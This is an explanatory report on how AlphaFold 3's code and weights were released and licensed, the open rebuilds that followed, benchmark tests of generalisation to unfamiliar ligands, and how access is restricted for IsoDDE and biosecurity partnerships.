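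Leaving viral data out of Evo 2's training was more precise than withholding the whole model, but others could partly undo it. After Black and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses, it was better at predicting other human-virus sequences that they had held out. They needed suitable data and some expertise to do this, so the omission was still an obstacle. But their result supports the argument for keeping some models on a server, where the operator can prevent this kind of retraining.

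The third case is a 2025 paper in *Science*, by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, about how companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, some people urged the researchers before publication to disclose everything so that others could reproduce and extend the work, and others urged restraint. The researchers published the paper and placed the sensitive data and methods with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which sorts the material into tiers. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of experts reviews each request.

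DeepMind's later procedure for the AlphaFold 3 weights also requires applicants to identify themselves. They give their name, country and organization, and the only other question, according to Boston University's instructions to its researchers, is whether they will share the weights with colleagues. They do not have to say what they want to model. Google alone decides who gets access, whereas the *Science* paper left that decision to an outside body. DeepMind's procedure does leave a record of who has the weights, and each copy carries an identifier tied to the application. That could help to trace a leak, whether to a competitor or to someone more dangerous.

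## What did the November 2024 release make available, and what did others build?

On 11 November 2024, DeepMind put AlphaFold 3's inference code on GitHub, where anyone could download it. Its Creative Commons license barred commercial use and required anyone who shared a modified version to share it on the same terms (Google DeepMind, 2024).

People had to apply to Google for the weights. On the request form, Google DeepMind promises an answer in two or three business days and leaves the decision to Google's "sole discretion". Under the terms The Decoder quoted at the time, only non-commercial organizations such as universities, non-profits and government bodies qualified, and their researchers could not act on behalf of a company. The terms covered the model's output as well as its weights, so a drug company could not get around them by having a university run its predictions.

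DeepMind did not release the training code. A year later, according to Drug Discovery Online (2025), academics could still use AlphaFold 3 only for inference. The release let them run it in bulk, on drug-like molecules and with their own sequence alignments, but they could not retrain it on selected structures to see what it learns, as the developers of OpenFold had done with AlphaFold 2.

| Layer | May 2024 | November 2024 | June 2026 |
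|---|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Not released | Anyone, for non-commercial use | Anyone, for any use |
| Weights | Not released | Approved non-commercial applicants | Approved non-commercial applicants |
| Training code | Not released | Not released | Not released |

*Nature* published a three-sentence addendum about the release on 27 November. In it, Abramson and colleagues linked to the inference code but did not mention the license or the weights, which Google may refuse to provide.

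### "Open source" or "more open"

*Nature*'s news story about the release seems to have had two headlines. On the day of the release, Goddard sent it to a software mailing list as "AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source". The forum post *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* carries both that headline and a milder one ending "now more open". The story's text also appears in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

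By the usual definition, anyone can use open-source software for any purpose, including business. The November license did not allow that, even for the code. VentureBeat (2024) still wrote of an "open-source release", though it explained that the weights required Google's permission. Ouyang, writing for a research center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called AlphaFold 3 "not fully open-source". In 2025, the developers of a rival model still called it "closed-source", which seems too harsh for a program that anyone can read and modify.

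By June 2026, Google DeepMind had removed part of the objection by moving the code to the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use. The project's main page gives no date or reason for the change. The weights still have their own terms, and people may use them only if they received them directly from Google. A company can therefore build DeepMind's code into a product, but it has to write training code and produce its own weights.

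The public weights are also still those from 2024. According to the release notes for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold v3.0.2*, the same weights work with every version numbered 3.0.x, and the second digit changes only when there is a new model. The latest tests published as of November 2026 used version 3.0.4. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, so a successor from the same group looks unlikely.

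### The rebuilt versions

Several companies had built their own versions of AlphaFold 3 before its code was released. Baidu, the Chinese search company, released HelixFold3 in August 2024, and the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. CBIRT, a bioinformatics news site, also lists Protenix, from TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, and a version from Ligo Biosciences that had no restrictions on use but could do less.

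The MIT group that built Boltz-1 wanted an equivalent of AlphaFold 3 that companies could also use. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) dates the Boltz-1 preprint to 20 November 2024, nine days after DeepMind's release, and says the dispute over AlphaFold 3 spurred the project.

University groups followed in 2025. In September, developers in the Rosetta community, a network of laboratories that share protein-modeling software, released RosettaFold-3. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* describes it as narrowing the gap between AlphaFold 3 and the open versions, and as better than its predecessors at getting the handedness of molecules right, a known weakness of AlphaFold 3. The developers released their prepared training data along with the code and weights. Rosetta Commons' *AtomWorks & RosettaFold3 (in Foundry) now open-source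 on GitHub* calls it the leading open-source method, but that is the community's own assessment.

People who had been at the center of the protest built OpenFold3. Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia led the work with groups at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Seoul National University, and the OpenFold Consortium released a preview in October 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license. In March 2026, the consortium also published the training data and training code, so outsiders can retrain a model of this kind from scratch. The consortium reported results competitive with AlphaFold 3 for most types of molecule but acknowledged that predicting how antibodies bind their targets needed more work. The model was still unfinished in May 2026, when OpenFold listed "full parity on all modalities with AlphaFold3" among its work in progress.

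Drug companies had a use for a model they could retrain. Before the OpenFold3 preview came out, five of them had already joined a project to train the model on their private data without sharing that data with one another, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

### What withholding the code protected

The versions released before 11 November 2024 are the best evidence of how far people could get with the pseudocode, because later developers could look at DeepMind's code. Boltz-1 is nearly as good evidence, since it came out only nine days after that date and its developers can hardly have done much of the work in that time. Going by these dates, withholding the code delayed the first rebuilt version by less than four months, and a fully open one that companies could use by about six and a half months.

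DeepMind's lead in accuracy lasted much longer. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery*, from May 2026, still rates AlphaFold 3 above the Boltz models for predicting structures. An independent comparison published the same month gave it a slight advantage over Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, although all four have very similar designs. The researchers suggest that the difference may come from training time, how the developers sampled the data and similar choices. A rival can copy an algorithm from a good description, but has to find many of these choices by trial and error, and each serious attempt requires an expensive training run.

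Keeping the code secret was worth much less than keeping the weights secret, which may be why DeepMind could later allow commercial use of the code but not the weights. By June 2026, a company could use Boltz-1 or OpenFold3 with weights included, so DeepMind seems to have had little to gain by continuing to restrict its code.

The delay still created extra work for academics. AlQuraishi's group had started its rebuild by May 2024 and needed 17 months to reach a preview, longer than the "months" predicted in the protest letter for the programming alone. Some of the work was new, though. OpenFold3 came with training code, which DeepMind never released, and the Boltz developers went on to predict how strongly a drug binds, which AlphaFold 3 does not do.

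### Tests on unfamiliar ligands

Once researchers could run AlphaFold 3 on their own computers, they could test how well it handles new drug-like molecules. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this, Runs N' Poses, in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes solved by X-ray crystallography and released after 30 September 2021, when the models' training data ended.

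Experimenters often solve the same protein again with a slightly different drug, so a complex with a later date can still resemble one in the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues therefore compared each test complex with the training data and gave it a similarity score from 0 to 100. They multiplied the share of the binding pocket that matched a known pocket by the overlap between the two ligands in shape and chemistry. For example, a complex scores 40 if 80% of its pocket matches a known pocket and the ligands overlap by 50%.

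They gave AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 the same sequence alignments and generated 25 predictions per complex with each model. They counted a prediction as a success if the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its true position and the distances between ligand and protein were accurate.

All four models did worse as the complexes became less similar to those in their training data. They usually predicted the protein correctly, and AlphaFold 3 modeled the shape of the binding pocket well in 92% of cases, but they were poor at placing a ligand in a way that did not appear in the training data.

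The team used Glide, a conventional docking program, to check whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder. Given the true shape of the protein, Glide did about equally well at every level of similarity, which suggests that the physics was no more difficult. The team also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar training complex. This did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 on familiar complexes, but it had an unfair advantage because the team used the correct answer to choose which complex to copy.

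These results change what AlphaFold 3's 76% success rate in the *Nature* paper means. By Škrinjar and colleagues' measure, 87% of the complexes in the PoseBusters benchmark score above 50 for similarity to the training data, which they think explains why such models score highly on it. The 76% is probably a fair estimate for a chemist adjusting a known drug but much too high for one looking for a new kind of molecule.

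More data of the same kind may not help. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, was trained on more than 25,000 additional entries from the Protein Data Bank but was no better at predicting unfamiliar complexes. Škrinjar and colleagues think the field needs both more varied data and better model designs. OpenBind, one attempt to supply such data, released an open model in August 2026 with 717 new ligand-bound structures for testing (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*).

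The comparison also weakens the *Nature* paper's finding that the model's confidence scores track its accuracy. When Škrinjar and colleagues used those scores to choose among the 25 predictions for a single complex, the choice was usually not much better than a random one. Both findings can be true, because the scores may separate easy complexes from hard ones without identifying the best of several similar predictions.

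Other tests are broadly consistent with this. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* found that AlphaFold 3 performed best overall when a protein had many known relatives to align, and Chai-1 when it did not. All such models had difficulty with new binding positions. Results were more encouraging in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, which covered 489 usable ligands bound to one protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 each placed more than half of them within 2 ångströms, which is accurate enough to be useful, at least for this protein. An open model did about as well as AlphaFold 3, whose use is restricted.

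### The same seed on different chips

Even the code and weights are not quite enough to reproduce a result. In *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, Pazienza (2026) ran AlphaFold 3 on several kinds of chip with identical inputs, weights and seeds. In 18% of 300 predictions, switching between two generations of Google's AI chips changed which of a seed's five candidate structures ranked first.

The cause seems to be rounding. Different chips add numbers in a different order, which slightly alters the results and can reverse the ranking of two candidates with almost the same score. The structures barely changed. The top prediction switched between correct and incorrect in fewer than 4% of cases, compared with about 10% when Pazienza changed the seed. But with five seeds per complex, the overall success rate differed by up to 6.7 percentage points between chips, which could easily reorder closely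 matched models in a benchmark. Pazienza found that more precise arithmetic made the chips' results agree almost every time.

### IsoDDE

Isomorphic Labs disclosed far less about its next system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), which it announced on 10 February 2026 (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). IsoDDE predicts structures, estimates how strongly a drug will bind and looks for pockets on a protein where a drug might fit. The company published a 27-page technical report of results, but no code or weights and very little about the method. Max Jaderberg, by then Isomorphic's president, said the models were "profoundly different" from other efforts, and the company did not plan to explain how, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

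The results address the weakness that outsiders had found in AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic reports that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses, those with similarity scores up to 20. It also reports 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions of antibodies bound to their targets, in a test of 334 complexes.

The first claim probably depends on a small sample, since only 76 of the 2,073 complexes in the version of the *Runs N' Poses* benchmark hosted by Polaris are in that group. More importantly, outsiders cannot run IsoDDE to check either claim. AlQuraishi still told Scientific American that the advance was "on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but that "we know nothing of the details".

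Without those details, scientists can't tell whether the improvement comes from a new method or from data that nobody else has. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to drug companies' private structures. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his team was still finding improvements with public data. If he is right, others may catch up without a description of the method, though probably more slowly than they did with AlphaFold 3.

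In July 2026, the company Aureka released OpenDDE, which it calls an open-source drug discovery engine (Aureka, 2026). The name suggests an open counterpart to IsoDDE, but a press release is weak evidence that the two perform alike.

### Access for trusted partners

On 16 July 2026, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published *Our approach to bioresilience*, a statement on protecting society from outbreaks and biological attacks. They said they were making AI models and agents available to "trusted partners" and had formed more than 15 partnerships in the past year with governments, biosecurity organizations and research groups. DeepMind is giving trusted researchers its latest systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* reports that Google's safety framework classes such access as a "low-risk" restricted release, as opposed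 to a public one.

IsoDDE has a narrower role in the program. Isomorphic has set up a unit that will use IsoDDE to design drugs and other countermeasures during new outbreaks, in support of governments and non-profits. This suggests that partners would receive Isomorphic's designs but not the software.

The statement does not explain how an organization becomes trusted. Access to AlphaFold 3's weights depended on whether an applicant was commercial. Trust is a more natural test for preventing misuse, but it gives the companies more discretion. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs cite misuse by "threat actors" as a reason for safeguards on their models in general, but not as the reason for keeping IsoDDE private.
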